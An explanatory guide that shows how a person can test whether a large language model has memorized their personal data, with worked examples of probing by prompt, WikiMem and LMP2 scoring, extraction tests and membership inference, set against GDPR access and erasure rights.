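# How to find out whether a large language model has memorized a person's data

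## What has to be shown, and why it is hard

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. The companies and research groups that make or offer the models, called providers, train them on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. The web contains a great deal of personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). A chatbot can reproduce some of this data when a user asks about somebody by name. A data subject who wants their data corrected or deleted must first find out whether the model holds it.

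The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people three relevant rights. The right of access (Article 15) lets them learn whether an organisation processes their data and see that data. The right to rectification (Article 16) lets them have inaccurate data corrected. The right to erasure (Article 17), also called the right to be forgotten, lets them have data deleted on certain grounds. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) notes that an organisation has one month to answer an access request. In practice, correction and deletion depend on access, since it is hard to request the removal of data one cannot identify.

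### From the search box to the prompt

The right to be forgotten began with a case about Google search. Mario Costeja González looked up his name, found a newspaper advertisement that concerned him, and asked for its removal. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that search engines must remove personal data from their results when the person concerned asks, subject to a balancing of interests.

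*Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman et al., 2023) compares language models with that case. A search engine keeps an index that links words to the pages on which they occur, so people can search for their own name and object to a particular result. A language model has no such list of entries. People can inspect the training data, which providers often keep secret, or prompt the model, but its answers may not cover everything it has stored.

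Invented statements, usually called hallucinations, are even harder to find reliably. Zhang and colleagues found no "stable and robust way" to access them. In April 2024, they gave ChatGPT the same prompt about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate conversations. The two answers contained different errors, on points that included the date of death, so anyone who had checked only once would have missed some of them. (The GDPR does not protect the dead, but the same failure could occur with a living person.)

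### Why there is no record to look up

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Trend, Zhang and Rakotoarivelo (2023), writing for CSIRO, compare this to an Australian hearing "Aussie, Aussie, Aussie" and replying "oi, oi, oi".

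Training makes the probabilities useful. At each position in the training text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and a large model has billions of them. A sentence about someone changes a great many weights by tiny amounts rather than being stored under that person's name, and all the other training text changes the same weights.

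Someone with a full copy of the weights could therefore read every number without finding a birthplace. Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that, unlike a search engine, a model stores information implicitly across its parameters, with no direct link back to any document. Regulators have disagreed over whether such weights contain personal data at all, but the French data protection authority, CNIL, takes a similar view of the technical side. According to its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), each piece of data makes only a "diffuse" contribution to the model, and a provider generally cannot identify everything its model has memorized about a given person unless that person supplies further information. So even the provider has to test its model by examining its outputs.

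Most of the finer probes rest on one quantity, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w_t$ after all the tokens before it. A lower value means a likelier text. Take an invented person, Hanne Quistrup, a physiotherapist born in Copenhagen. Suppose that after the words "Hanne Quistrup was born in" a model gives "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.20 and "Odense" 0.02. With natural logarithms, the city adds about 1.6 to the NLL of one sentence and 3.9 to that of the other, and everything before the city is identical. The model finds Copenhagen likelier. That may have nothing to do with Quistrup, because Copenhagen is much the larger city and turns up more often in any text about Denmark.

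### Four claims that people run together

Suppose further that in 2016 a running club put a notice on its website: "Hanne Quistrup, born in Copenhagen, treats members at the clubhouse on Tuesday evenings." When Quistrup says years later that a model "has" her data, she could mean any of these:

- Membership: the notice was in the model's training data.
- Reproduction: given the first half of the notice, the model outputs the second half.
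- Association: the model links Copenhagen with her name, and does so stably, however one words the question.
- Statement: the model outputs something about her, true or false, for example that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019.

Membership implies none of the others. A provider can train a model on the notice once, among billions of other pages, and the model may be unable to complete it or connect her with Copenhagen. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) states that models tend to memorize duplicated data and data about unusual individuals first, so a model is more likely to memorize a notice that fifty other sites copied than one that nobody copied.

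Even if a model reproduces a passage word for word, that does not prove the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some remained in the training data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others, such as counting sequences, were so predictable that a model could continue them without having seen them. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. They therefore use the term "extraction" only when someone has both obtained the completion and verified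 that the text was in the training data.

If the model completes Quistrup's notice because it trained on a lightly edited copy, her data was still in the training set, and only the claim about that particular web page fails. The predictable passages are a bigger worry, because a model might produce a phrase like "Treats members at the clubhouse on Tuesday evenings" for any club physiotherapist.

A model may also complete a text and still fail a plain question about its content. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the source passage up to that point, with or without a direct question at the end. They counted it as known only if the model could answer differently worded questions in both directions, from the subject to the fact and from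 the fact to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Recall failed most often for obscure subjects and for reversed questions such as "Which physiotherapist born in Copenhagen treats the club's members?" Private individuals are more obscure than almost anyone with a Wikipedia page, so recall is probably worse for them, though the experiment did not cover them. The 95–98% figure does not carry over to them either, because providers prioritize Wikipedia in training.

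A model may encode associations that it never outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person, to three open-weight models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not output it once in 1,000 attempts. If Quistrup asks a chatbot about herself ten times and gets nothing, she has learned little about whether its weights encode her data. CNIL likewise says that a quick test can demonstrate memorization but cannot rule it out. Given Liu and colleagues' findings, even an output that matches the data is doubtful evidence of memorization when the passage is short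 or formulaic.

A model can produce the fraud conviction even if no training text contains it and no stable association lies behind it, and the conviction may be gone in the next conversation, as with the professor's date of death. It still matters legally, because outputs about an identifiable person may count as personal data "regardless of their accuracy", according to earlier CNIL guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). That the model made a statement is also the easiest of the four claims to prove, because a saved transcript shows it. The transcript may be nearly enough for someone complaining about the false statement itself, but it does little to show that the provider trained on a particular page.

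The list deliberately leaves out memorization, the term most people use. Memorization means that the model's weights store specific training content beyond what the model could guess from general patterns. It is one possible explanation of a reproduction or an association. Showing it requires establishing membership and providing some evidence that the model would have behaved differently if it had not been trained on the text.

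### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers "Copenhagen" when asked where Quistrup was born. This doesn't prove that the model memorized her data. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways a model can arrive at a correct answer about a person. It may have memorized a specific record, here the club's notice. It may have inferred a Danish city from a cue in the prompt, here the Danish-looking name. It may have combined indirect details, such as one page that describes the club's unnamed physiotherapist as a Copenhagen native and another that names Quistrup as the club's physiotherapist. Or it may have fallen back on a population-wide guess, because Copenhagen is a likely birthplace for anyone from Denmark.

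All four routes produce the same word. Repeating the question does not distinguish them, because a good guess can be as stable as a memorized answer. The model's confidence does not distinguish them either. When Staufer and colleagues tested eight models on names that belong to nobody, most of the models still gave some answers with high confidence, such as "+1" for a phone number and "ambidextrous" for handedness.

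Predictions about ordinary people seem to depend a good deal on cues in their names. In the same research, adults from EU countries checked what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted about them. Those who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background rated 50.3% of the predictions as accurate, compared with 28.4% among the rest. This gap is consistent with the model often inferring traits from the name, but it may have other causes as well, because the participants chose which traits to test and judged the answers themselves.

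A full date of birth has more than 35,000 possible values, so a model that gets one right has very probably drawn on a record of it. A correct sex or native language is weaker evidence because it is easier to guess. But the inference from a date of birth depends on how many wrong answers were possible, which the output does not show, and it does not identify the record. Staufer and colleagues also needed information from outside the outputs, and had to ask participants whether they had ever shared the information online. In their terms, an audit based on outputs can establish association but not provenance, that is, where the association came from.

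The answer may not come from the model. Many chatbots search the web or consult an attached database before they reply, and CNIL warns that people can mistake what these components return for something in the model. If the chatbot found the club's notice through a web search, the transcript doesn't show that the model had memorized it.

### Which access allows which test

What a person can learn beyond the transcript depends mostly on what they have access to. A chat window shows only the words. Some developer interfaces also return probabilities, but Staufer and colleagues point out that chat interfaces score only the text the model generates, so a person cannot submit "Hanne Quistrup was born in Copenhagen" and read off its NLL. With open weights, they can compute the NLL of any sentence. Access to the training data lets them check membership, meaning whether a text was in that data, which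 is a separate question from whether the model memorized it.

The most direct evidence of memorization comes from comparing a model trained with the text to a reference model trained without it. Liu and colleagues did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Doing it for a commercial chatbot would mean repeating a training run that can take months.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it lets them test |
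|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Anyone with an account | Statements directly; reproduction and association by repeated prompting, where a miss proves little; not membership |
| Interface that returns probabilities | Developers, where the provider offers it | Association, more finely than by counting answers; usually only for text the model generates |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, if the provider has published the weights | Reproduction and association for any sentence, including some links that never appear in answers; membership only as a statistical guess |
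| Training data | The provider, if it kept the data; the public for a few open models | Membership, given a rule for when two texts count as the same; not what the weights retained |
| Ability to train reference models | Providers and well-funded research groups, mostly for small models | Whether a particular text changed the model's behaviour, and so memorization |

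## Questioning the model about a named person

Anyone with a chatbot account can type in a name and read the response. Several factors other than the model's weights can make that response misleading, but some preparation prevents most of these problems.

### Before the first question

Quistrup should switch off web search and chat memory (the feature that carries details from one conversation into the next) and ask each question in a new conversation. Otherwise, a chatbot that answers "Copenhagen" may have looked up the club's notice or may only be repeating what she typed last month. The question also must not contain the answer. She should ask "Where was Hanne Quistrup born?" rather than "Was Hanne Quistrup born in Copenhagen?", because a chatbot may answer yes to the second question even if it hasn't memorized her birthplace.

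The person questioning the model also needs to keep a record. Staufer and colleagues recommend recording the prompts, the model and its version, the times and the number of requests. The record should also include failed attempts, because one correct answer in forty attempts is much weaker evidence than thirty-five in forty.

Each question needs several wordings, because the result can depend on the phrasing. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Given "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi", the model correctly completed the last word as "Mikkeli", the Finnish town where the footballer was born. When "birth location" replaced "birthplace", Mikkeli fell far down the ranking of possible answers. Staufer and Morehouse expect larger models to be less sensitive to wording, but did not test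 this.

Finally, Quistrup should ask the same questions about invented people whose names carry the same cues as hers. A Danish woman's name such as Birthe Lodskov would do, provided a web search finds nobody called that. If the model also places Lodskov in Copenhagen, its answer about Quistrup is not evidence that it links the city to her name in particular.

Consumer checkers offer a quicker and cruder test. The website In the Weights asks several models who a person is, without web search, and combines the answers into a strength score. According to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, the top score is 996, for names like Mozart, and two of the outlet's staff scored 175 and 262. The site's description in beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* says it requests up to ten results per name, which helps when several people share a name. But the score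 mostly measures how recognizable a name is, so it is little help to someone who wants to know whether a model links them to a particular birthplace or diagnosis.

### Scoring a single fact with open weights

If a model's weights are open, a tester can do better than counting answers by comparing the probability the model assigns to a true fact with the probabilities it assigns to false ones. An early privacy audit, ProPILE (2023), gave a model all but one of a person's details and checked whether it supplied the missing one. According to Staufer, ProPILE covered only five kinds of data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and its developers evaluated it on a single small model.

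Staufer's own method, WikiMem, covers 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts, ranging from occupation to blood type and criminal convictions. It treats each fact as a triple of person, property and value, for example (Hanne Quistrup, place of birth, Copenhagen). The test uses eleven wordings of a probe sentence for each property and 100 alternative values taken from other people's entries. The software puts the true value and each alternative into the sentence in turn and gives each one a score:

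$$s(h,v) = \big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big]-\alpha\,\operatorname{avg}_{\tilde h}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the real name, $v$ the candidate value and $h_0$ a generic subject ("This person"). The average runs over similar-looking names $\tilde h$, such as "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much the real name raises the likelihood of the value compared with an unnamed person. The second measures how much a merely similar name raises it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to subtract. Staufer sets $\alpha$ to 1, at which point the generic person cancels out:

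$$s(h,v) = \operatorname{avg}_{\tilde h}\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)$$

The score is the average surprise at the value after similar names, minus the surprise after the real name. The example below uses an invented man, Colin Thackwray, born in Leeds. Its figures count only the surprise at the city, because the rest of the sentence adds the same amount to every candidate's score.

| Candidate | Surprise after the real name | Average surprise after similar names | Score |
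|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Leeds | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Bristol | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The model gives London a probability of about 14% and Leeds about 7%, so a chatbot built on it would probably answer "London". But London is about as likely for anyone with a similar name, whereas Thackwray's own name makes Leeds more than four times as likely. Leeds therefore ranks first, and the fact passes under WikiMem's rule for this wording. Because the test does not examine the training data, a pass is evidence of association, although Staufer calls it "memorization".

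For facts that pass, WikiMem also reports a strength. It takes the lead over the best false alternative, here 1.4, and asks how unusual that lead is:

$$z^* = \frac{\Delta^*-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Delta^*$ is the lead, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between each candidate's score and the best score among the other candidates. A strength of 3 means the true value's lead is three standard deviations above the average gap.

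Staufer ran the test on 15 models with 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. It covered occupation, languages, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Llama 3.1 8B reached 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known. Both figures are far above chance, since a random ranking would put a single true value first about 1% of the time. However, everyone in the lesser-known group had a Wikidata entry, which most private individuals don't have.

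The paper inconsistently describes these percentages as the share of wordings in which a true value ranked first, but also says that a fact failed if even one of its eleven wordings did. Under a lenient rule, which passes a fact if any wording succeeds, Llama 3.1 8B scored above 80% on every property for the well-known group. Staufer gives no lenient figure for the others. The lenient rule also passes more facts by chance. In eleven independent random rankings, the true value would come first at least once about 10% of the time. Staufer suggests that the rule may still be enough for legal purposes, since the question under the GDPR is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means.

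Results varied widely between models. Mistral-Small-24B, which is three times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 6.9% for the lesser-known people, and 46 of the 100 had no passing fact. A negative result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Compressing the models to 4 bits per weight, which lets them run on cheaper hardware, made almost no difference, but at 1 or 2 bits they did much worse.

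WikiMem can also miss things that a chatbot would readily output. When Staufer and Morehouse reran it on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the rate for the sex or gender of famous people was under 6%. Staufer suspects that safety training caused this. The subtraction may also be partly responsible, because a misspelled woman's name often still looks like a woman's name, and the score removes what the two names have in common. This is reasonable when looking for a link with one particular name, but it does not show what the model will output about the person.

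### The same idea through a chat interface

A chat interface does not score a sentence a user supplies, so Staufer and Morehouse built LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe). The user enters a full name, picks from 50 features and types in the true values. The browser cuts each value to its first two characters. For a birthplace, the model might receive "Hanne Quistrup's birthplace is Co" with an instruction to correct the fragmented last word. The software repeats this in up to five wordings and also tries each wording with 20 random two-character decoys, one per request. A feature with five wordings and one true value therefore takes 105 requests.

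LMP2 then ranks the completions, giving 95% of the weight to how often a value appears and 5% to its probability, after subtracting a baseline in which "Person" replaces the name. It also reports a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is high when one value dominates. This score measures agreement among the model's completions, so it can be high even when the value is wrong.

Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on eight models: three small open ones, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A. They used the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names, and confidence was higher for the famous people on most models. For the famous people, about 83% of the birth dates that the method selected from GPT-4o's output were marked correct. The automatic marking accepted any answer close enough in meaning to the true one, so it may have counted some near misses as correct.

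The comparison with invented names is weaker than it looks. To make sure the names belonged to nobody, the researchers paired given names and surnames from different origins, so the invented names gave less clear cultural cues than real names do. Invented people also have no true birthplace or eye colour, so their probes presumably contained only decoys, while the probes for famous people also contained the start of the right answer. Either difference could make the model more confident about famous people even if it had stored no facts about them.

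The more relevant test for someone like Quistrup involved 303 EU residents, who each chose three features and judged GPT-4o's answers. The headline result is that GPT-4o generated 11 of the 50 features with at least 60% accuracy. Two of those eleven rest on very few people: awards received (2 of 3 correct) and the number of people the participant had killed (7 of 8), for which zero is a safe guess. The other results look quite different depending on the feature:

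| Feature | Participants who chose it | Correct top answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 101 |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 |
| Native language | 56 | 43 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 |
| Place of birth | 39 | 15 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 2 |
| Occupation | 30 | 2 |
| Height | 47 | 0 |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4o did well on traits with few possible values and badly on almost everything that would single a person out. It produced no correct medical conditions or phone numbers, but this is weak evidence that it can't, because few participants chose to test them. Even if GPT-4o could produce the medical conditions of 25% of such participants, a test of nine people would find none about 8% of the time. Respondents to an earlier survey had named phone numbers and medical conditions, along with homes, as their greatest worries. Testing also carries a privacy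 risk, since the provider receives the name and the first two characters of each value.

Accuracy was 60.8% for features that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. This is consistent with memorization, but features that are easy to guess, such as sex and native language, were also among those most often online. Occupation was online for 25 of the 30 people who chose it, yet GPT-4o got only two right. The higher accuracy for people whose names reveal their background, described in the previous section, suggests that GPT-4o was inferring features from cultural cues. So does its accuracy for people with rare names (45.6%), which was no higher than for people with common ones (50.0%). If GPT-4o were mostly retrieving individual records, a rare name should have made the right record easier to find.

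The newest model in the audit was GPT-5, and the participants tested only the older GPT-4o. None of these accuracy figures can replace testing the models that chatbots use in late 2026.

### What the first two letters give away

GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for less common eye colours. Staufer and Morehouse argue that this is hard to explain if the model was only guessing the most common answer, because guessing brown for everyone would have produced poor results for blue-eyed participants. They call the analysis exploratory and accept that cues in participants' names may explain some of the pattern.

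The probe gives the model the start of the correct answer. Five of the 105 requests ended in "bl" for a blue-eyed participant and in "br" for a brown-eyed one, and a model with no information about either person could complete both correctly. The software builds its textual decoys from a consonant and a vowel, in either order, or from two vowels, so "bl" and "br" appear only in requests based on the participant's own answer. Five completions of "blue" may be enough to rank it first if the decoy requests produce many different values, though "brown" could still rank above it if most of them produce that. Subtracting the "Person" baseline barely helps, because it adjusts only the probabilities, which make up 5% of the ranking.

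The appendix has no control that would settle this. It reports a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 0 to 50 decoys, but every run included the true first letters. The success rate stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%, even with no decoys, which suggests that the decoys were weak alternatives to the true letters. A proper control would withhold the true letters, or offer "bl" and "br" equally often for every person and compare how often the model chooses each.

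The two-letter hint cannot explain all the results, and the answers about occupation were clearly still poor with it. But two letters fit many jobs, whereas they nearly determine the answer when the choice is between "male" and "female" or among a few eye colours, the kinds of features on which GPT-4o did best. The blue-eyes result is therefore weak evidence that the model links an eye colour with a particular person's name. Anyone repeating the test by hand would do better to leave the letters out.

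### Defaults, namesakes, old facts and silence

Models also tend to repeat certain wrong answers. Besides "ambidextrous" and "+1", mentioned in the previous section, Staufer and Morehouse found biased defaults such as "blonde" for hair colour and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. For the websites on which famous people had accounts, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the selected answers were correct. The invented names help to expose such defaults, because models should give the same answers for them too.

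A name may also belong to several people. If another Hanne Quistrup is a lawyer in Aarhus, a stable answer about a law degree may correctly describe the lawyer rather than the physiotherapist. Adding "the physiotherapist" to the question helps specify which person is meant, but Staufer and colleagues warn that extra context can push a model towards stereotyped answers. Extra context may also hide an association. In the WikiMem experiments, putting up to four true facts before the probe sentence lowered the success rate on every model. Quistrup should therefore ask with and without the detail, and add the same detail to the questions about invented names.

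Before starting, Quistrup should write down past facts about herself, such as former jobs and addresses, as well as current ones. Otherwise, she may think the model made up a former employer. An obscure former employer may be better evidence of a link than her current city, because it is harder to guess. She should also ask in Danish if the pages about her are in Danish. LMP2's probe sentences are only in English, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the audit shows for many users.

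A missing answer is the hardest result to interpret. The model may have encoded nothing about the person, or it may fail to recall what it has encoded, as Calderon and colleagues found with obscure subjects. It may also refuse to discuss private individuals. LMP2 cannot reliably separate these cases because it treats refusals as empty or baseline answers, so a model that refuses often may appear to have encoded less than it has. When LMP2 reports "no meaningful associations", it means only that confidence was below 15%, usually because the answers did not converge.

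Consumer chatbots also tend to have more safety filters than the developer interfaces that LMP2 uses, so a question refused in the chat window may get an answer through a developer interface. If Quistrup gets only refusals from both, she should record the result as unknown.

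## Testing whether the model saw or can reproduce a particular text

Suppose Quistrup has found the running club's 2016 notice in a web archive. The exact wording lets her run two tests that she could not run with a name alone. In an extraction test, she gives the model the opening of the notice and checks whether it outputs the rest. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether the text was in its training data.

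### Giving the model the opening

An extraction test takes a few minutes in a chat window. Quistrup takes the same precautions as for questions, pastes in the start of the text, and asks the model to continue it word for word. The pasted text must stop before the fact she wants to test, here at "Hanne Quistrup, born in".

A match is stronger evidence when the continuation is long and hard to guess. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual rules of thumb: the output should be unpredictable and about 50 tokens long, or two to three sentences, and the prompt should be short or random-looking so that the model cannot copy from it. The whole notice has only about twenty tokens, well short of 50. A long interview with Quistrup on a local news site would make a better test.

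The best-known early experiment, reported in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), searched for any memorized text rather than testing a chosen one. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, used membership tests to pick out 1,800 that might be memorized, and checked those against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorized. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. This showed that a model can output personal data from its training set, but such a search finds only what the model happens to output, which may not include anything about a particular person. Researchers have since extracted training data from a deployed chatbot as well.

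Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so one failed attempt means little. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 1 in 100,000, a thousand tries would have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a 90% chance would take about 230,000 tries.

With open weights, a tester can calculate *q* without generating any text, because *q* equals $e^{-\mathrm{NLL}}$ for the continuation when the software samples directly from the model's probabilities. If *q* is 1 in 100,000 for a 50-token continuation, the probability of each correct token is about 79% on average (geometric mean). Random sampling would almost never produce the whole passage, even though the model predicts it very well. Some developer interfaces let the user turn off the randomness, so that the software always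 picks the most likely token. If all 50 tokens had a probability near 79%, the model would then output the passage on the first attempt, so this setting is worth trying first.

Taking the model's most likely token at each step fails to reproduce a text if a different token is even slightly likelier at one position, and such positions are common. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) gave models long openings from their training data and counted how many of the next ten tokens in the original text were not the model's first choice. About 90% of the sequences had at least one such token, and they class these as partially memorized. They recovered some endings with one or two such tokens by comparing the model's probabilities with a second model's.

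The label "partially memorized" can include text the model hasn't memorized, since a model may get eight tokens out of ten right just because the phrase is common. But the result still means that Quistrup should record near misses. A phone number with one wrong digit fails a word-for-word test, but the match is very unlikely to be chance.

### From the loss test to LiRA

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without requiring the model to output it. Training raises the probability the model assigns to its training texts, so on average it should predict them better than other texts. The simplest test computes the text's loss, its negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, and reports membership if the loss falls below a threshold.

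The trouble is that an ordinary sentence has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), corrects for this with reference models:

1. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar text, so that about half of them train on the text in question and half do not.
2. The tester computes the text's loss under every reference model.
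3. The tester fits one bell curve to the losses from the models trained with the text, and another to the losses from the models trained without it.
4. The tester computes the text's loss under the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{with}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{without}}(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of text $x$ under the target model. Suppose the interview with Quistrup has an average loss of 3.10 under the models trained on it and 3.20 under the others, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the target model's loss is 3.05, the ratio is about 2.7, which means that this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the interview. That is weak evidence of membership. To decide whether the target trained on a text, the tester sets a threshold for the ratio that keeps the false positive rate, the share of outside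 texts wrongly reported as training texts, at a chosen level such as 1%.

LiRA needs many reference models, so for years nobody knew how well it would work on language models trained on web-scale data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models to find out, in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to about 50 million web texts. They measured the test's success by AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text above a random text that wasn't in the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

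When the models trained in the ordinary way, with a single pass through an amount of data suited to their size, AUC peaked at 0.699 for an 85-million-parameter model and was only 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made detection easier, and one model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 after ten passes through the data. Texts that came late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and longer texts tended to be easier than short ones. A short notice that a provider used once, early in training, is therefore among the hardest texts to detect.

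A membership test can have a respectable AUC and still give unreliable verdicts on individual texts. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. The data set was unusually small for the model, which made membership easier to detect, and AUC stayed at about 0.75 in every run. But with the false positive rate set at 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the training texts varied between runs in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. A real tester has only one model to test, so they cannot see this variation.

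A high membership score is also weak evidence that anyone could extract the text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for one model, 713 were training texts, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Hayes and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the correct next 50. The easiest text had a 0.67% chance per try, so about 340 tries would give a 90% chance of success. For most of the texts, the chance was around 10⁻⁴⁴, too low for any practical number of tries to succeed. So if Quistrup fails to extract the interview, that doesn't show it was absent from the training data.

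### Scores that measured dates and topics

The reported results of several earlier tests of membership inference were much better, with AUCs of 0.8 or more. In most of these tests, researchers did not know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated older texts as likely training texts and texts published after the model's cutoff date as outside texts. The two groups therefore differed in publication date as well as membership.

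*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters using a classifier that only counts words and never uses the model, so it cannot detect membership. On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia texts about events, the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.99, mainly by picking up years such as 2014 and 2023. The attack introduced alongside WikiMIA, which was designed to detect membership, scored only 0.74 on it against a 30-billion-parameter model.

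Such differences are hard to remove. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers had matched old books by original publication year. The word counter still separated them, at first by the standard text that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, adds to its books. It still reached 0.89 after the researchers cut off the first and last tenth of every book. When Meeus and colleagues instead used texts that a model's developers had randomly assigned to training or held back, published attacks barely beat guessing, both on short passages and on whole scientific papers.

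Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to include this control. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a saved copy of a partly trained model and compares texts it had already trained on with texts that came later in the same training run. Both groups come from the same source, so date and topic should not reveal which texts the model had seen. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches seen and unseen texts on quality, period and vocabulary, and adds a deliberately mismatched version so that researchers can see how much a mismatch inflates the scores.

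Some newer attacks do well even with a fair comparison, but on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller data set. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that looks only at positions where the model's first choice is wrong, and measures whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct token. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, it detected 66.3% of the training texts with a false positive rate of 1%. The training texts and outside texts came from the same data sets, so the test avoids WikiMIA's problem.

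The result depends heavily on how the developer fine-tuned the model. On another data set, detection fell from 82.6% to 1.5% when the researchers switched from adjusting all the weights to LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small number of added weights. Ilić and colleagues also acknowledge that membership inference often fails on large models trained on web-scale data. Their attack could help Quistrup if a clinic had fine-tuned a model on its patient records and she could get token probabilities from both that model and the original. She can't use it to find out whether a general chatbot was trained on the club's website.

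An auditor with more access can get better results on general models too. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a 2024 summary of the group's research, reports that about 1,000 texts already known to be in or out of the training data are enough to train a strong classifier. The classifier uses the model's gradients, which indicate how training on a text would change the weights. Hayes and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because their attack used only losses. But the method normally requires the weights and a sample of the training data, and few data subjects have both.

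### What one positive verdict is worth

The chance that a positive verdict is wrong depends on the test's false positive rate, the share of training texts the test detects, and how likely the text was to be in the training data before the test. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 1% of positive verdicts are wrong.

Suppose 10% of pages like the club's notice were in the training data, and that a test detects 5% of training texts with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 1,000 such pages, 100 were in the data, and the test flags 5 of them. It also flags 9 of the 900 that were not. The chance that a flagged page was in the training data is

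$$\frac{0.10\times0.05}{0.10\times0.05+0.90\times0.01}=\frac{0.005}{0.014}\approx 36\%$$

A positive result therefore raises the probability that the page was in the training data from 10% to 36%, so it probably still wasn't. A negative result lowers the probability only to about 9.6%. If the test detected 66.3% of training texts, as the attack on the fine-tuned GPT-2 did, a positive result would raise the probability to 88%.

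### Why a score does not prove training

The calculation assumes a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody outside the provider can know this rate for a commercial model. It is how often the test would report membership if the provider had trained the same model without the text. To measure it, a tester would need the rest of the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training many times. Their objection therefore applies to future attacks on ordinary text as much as to present ones.

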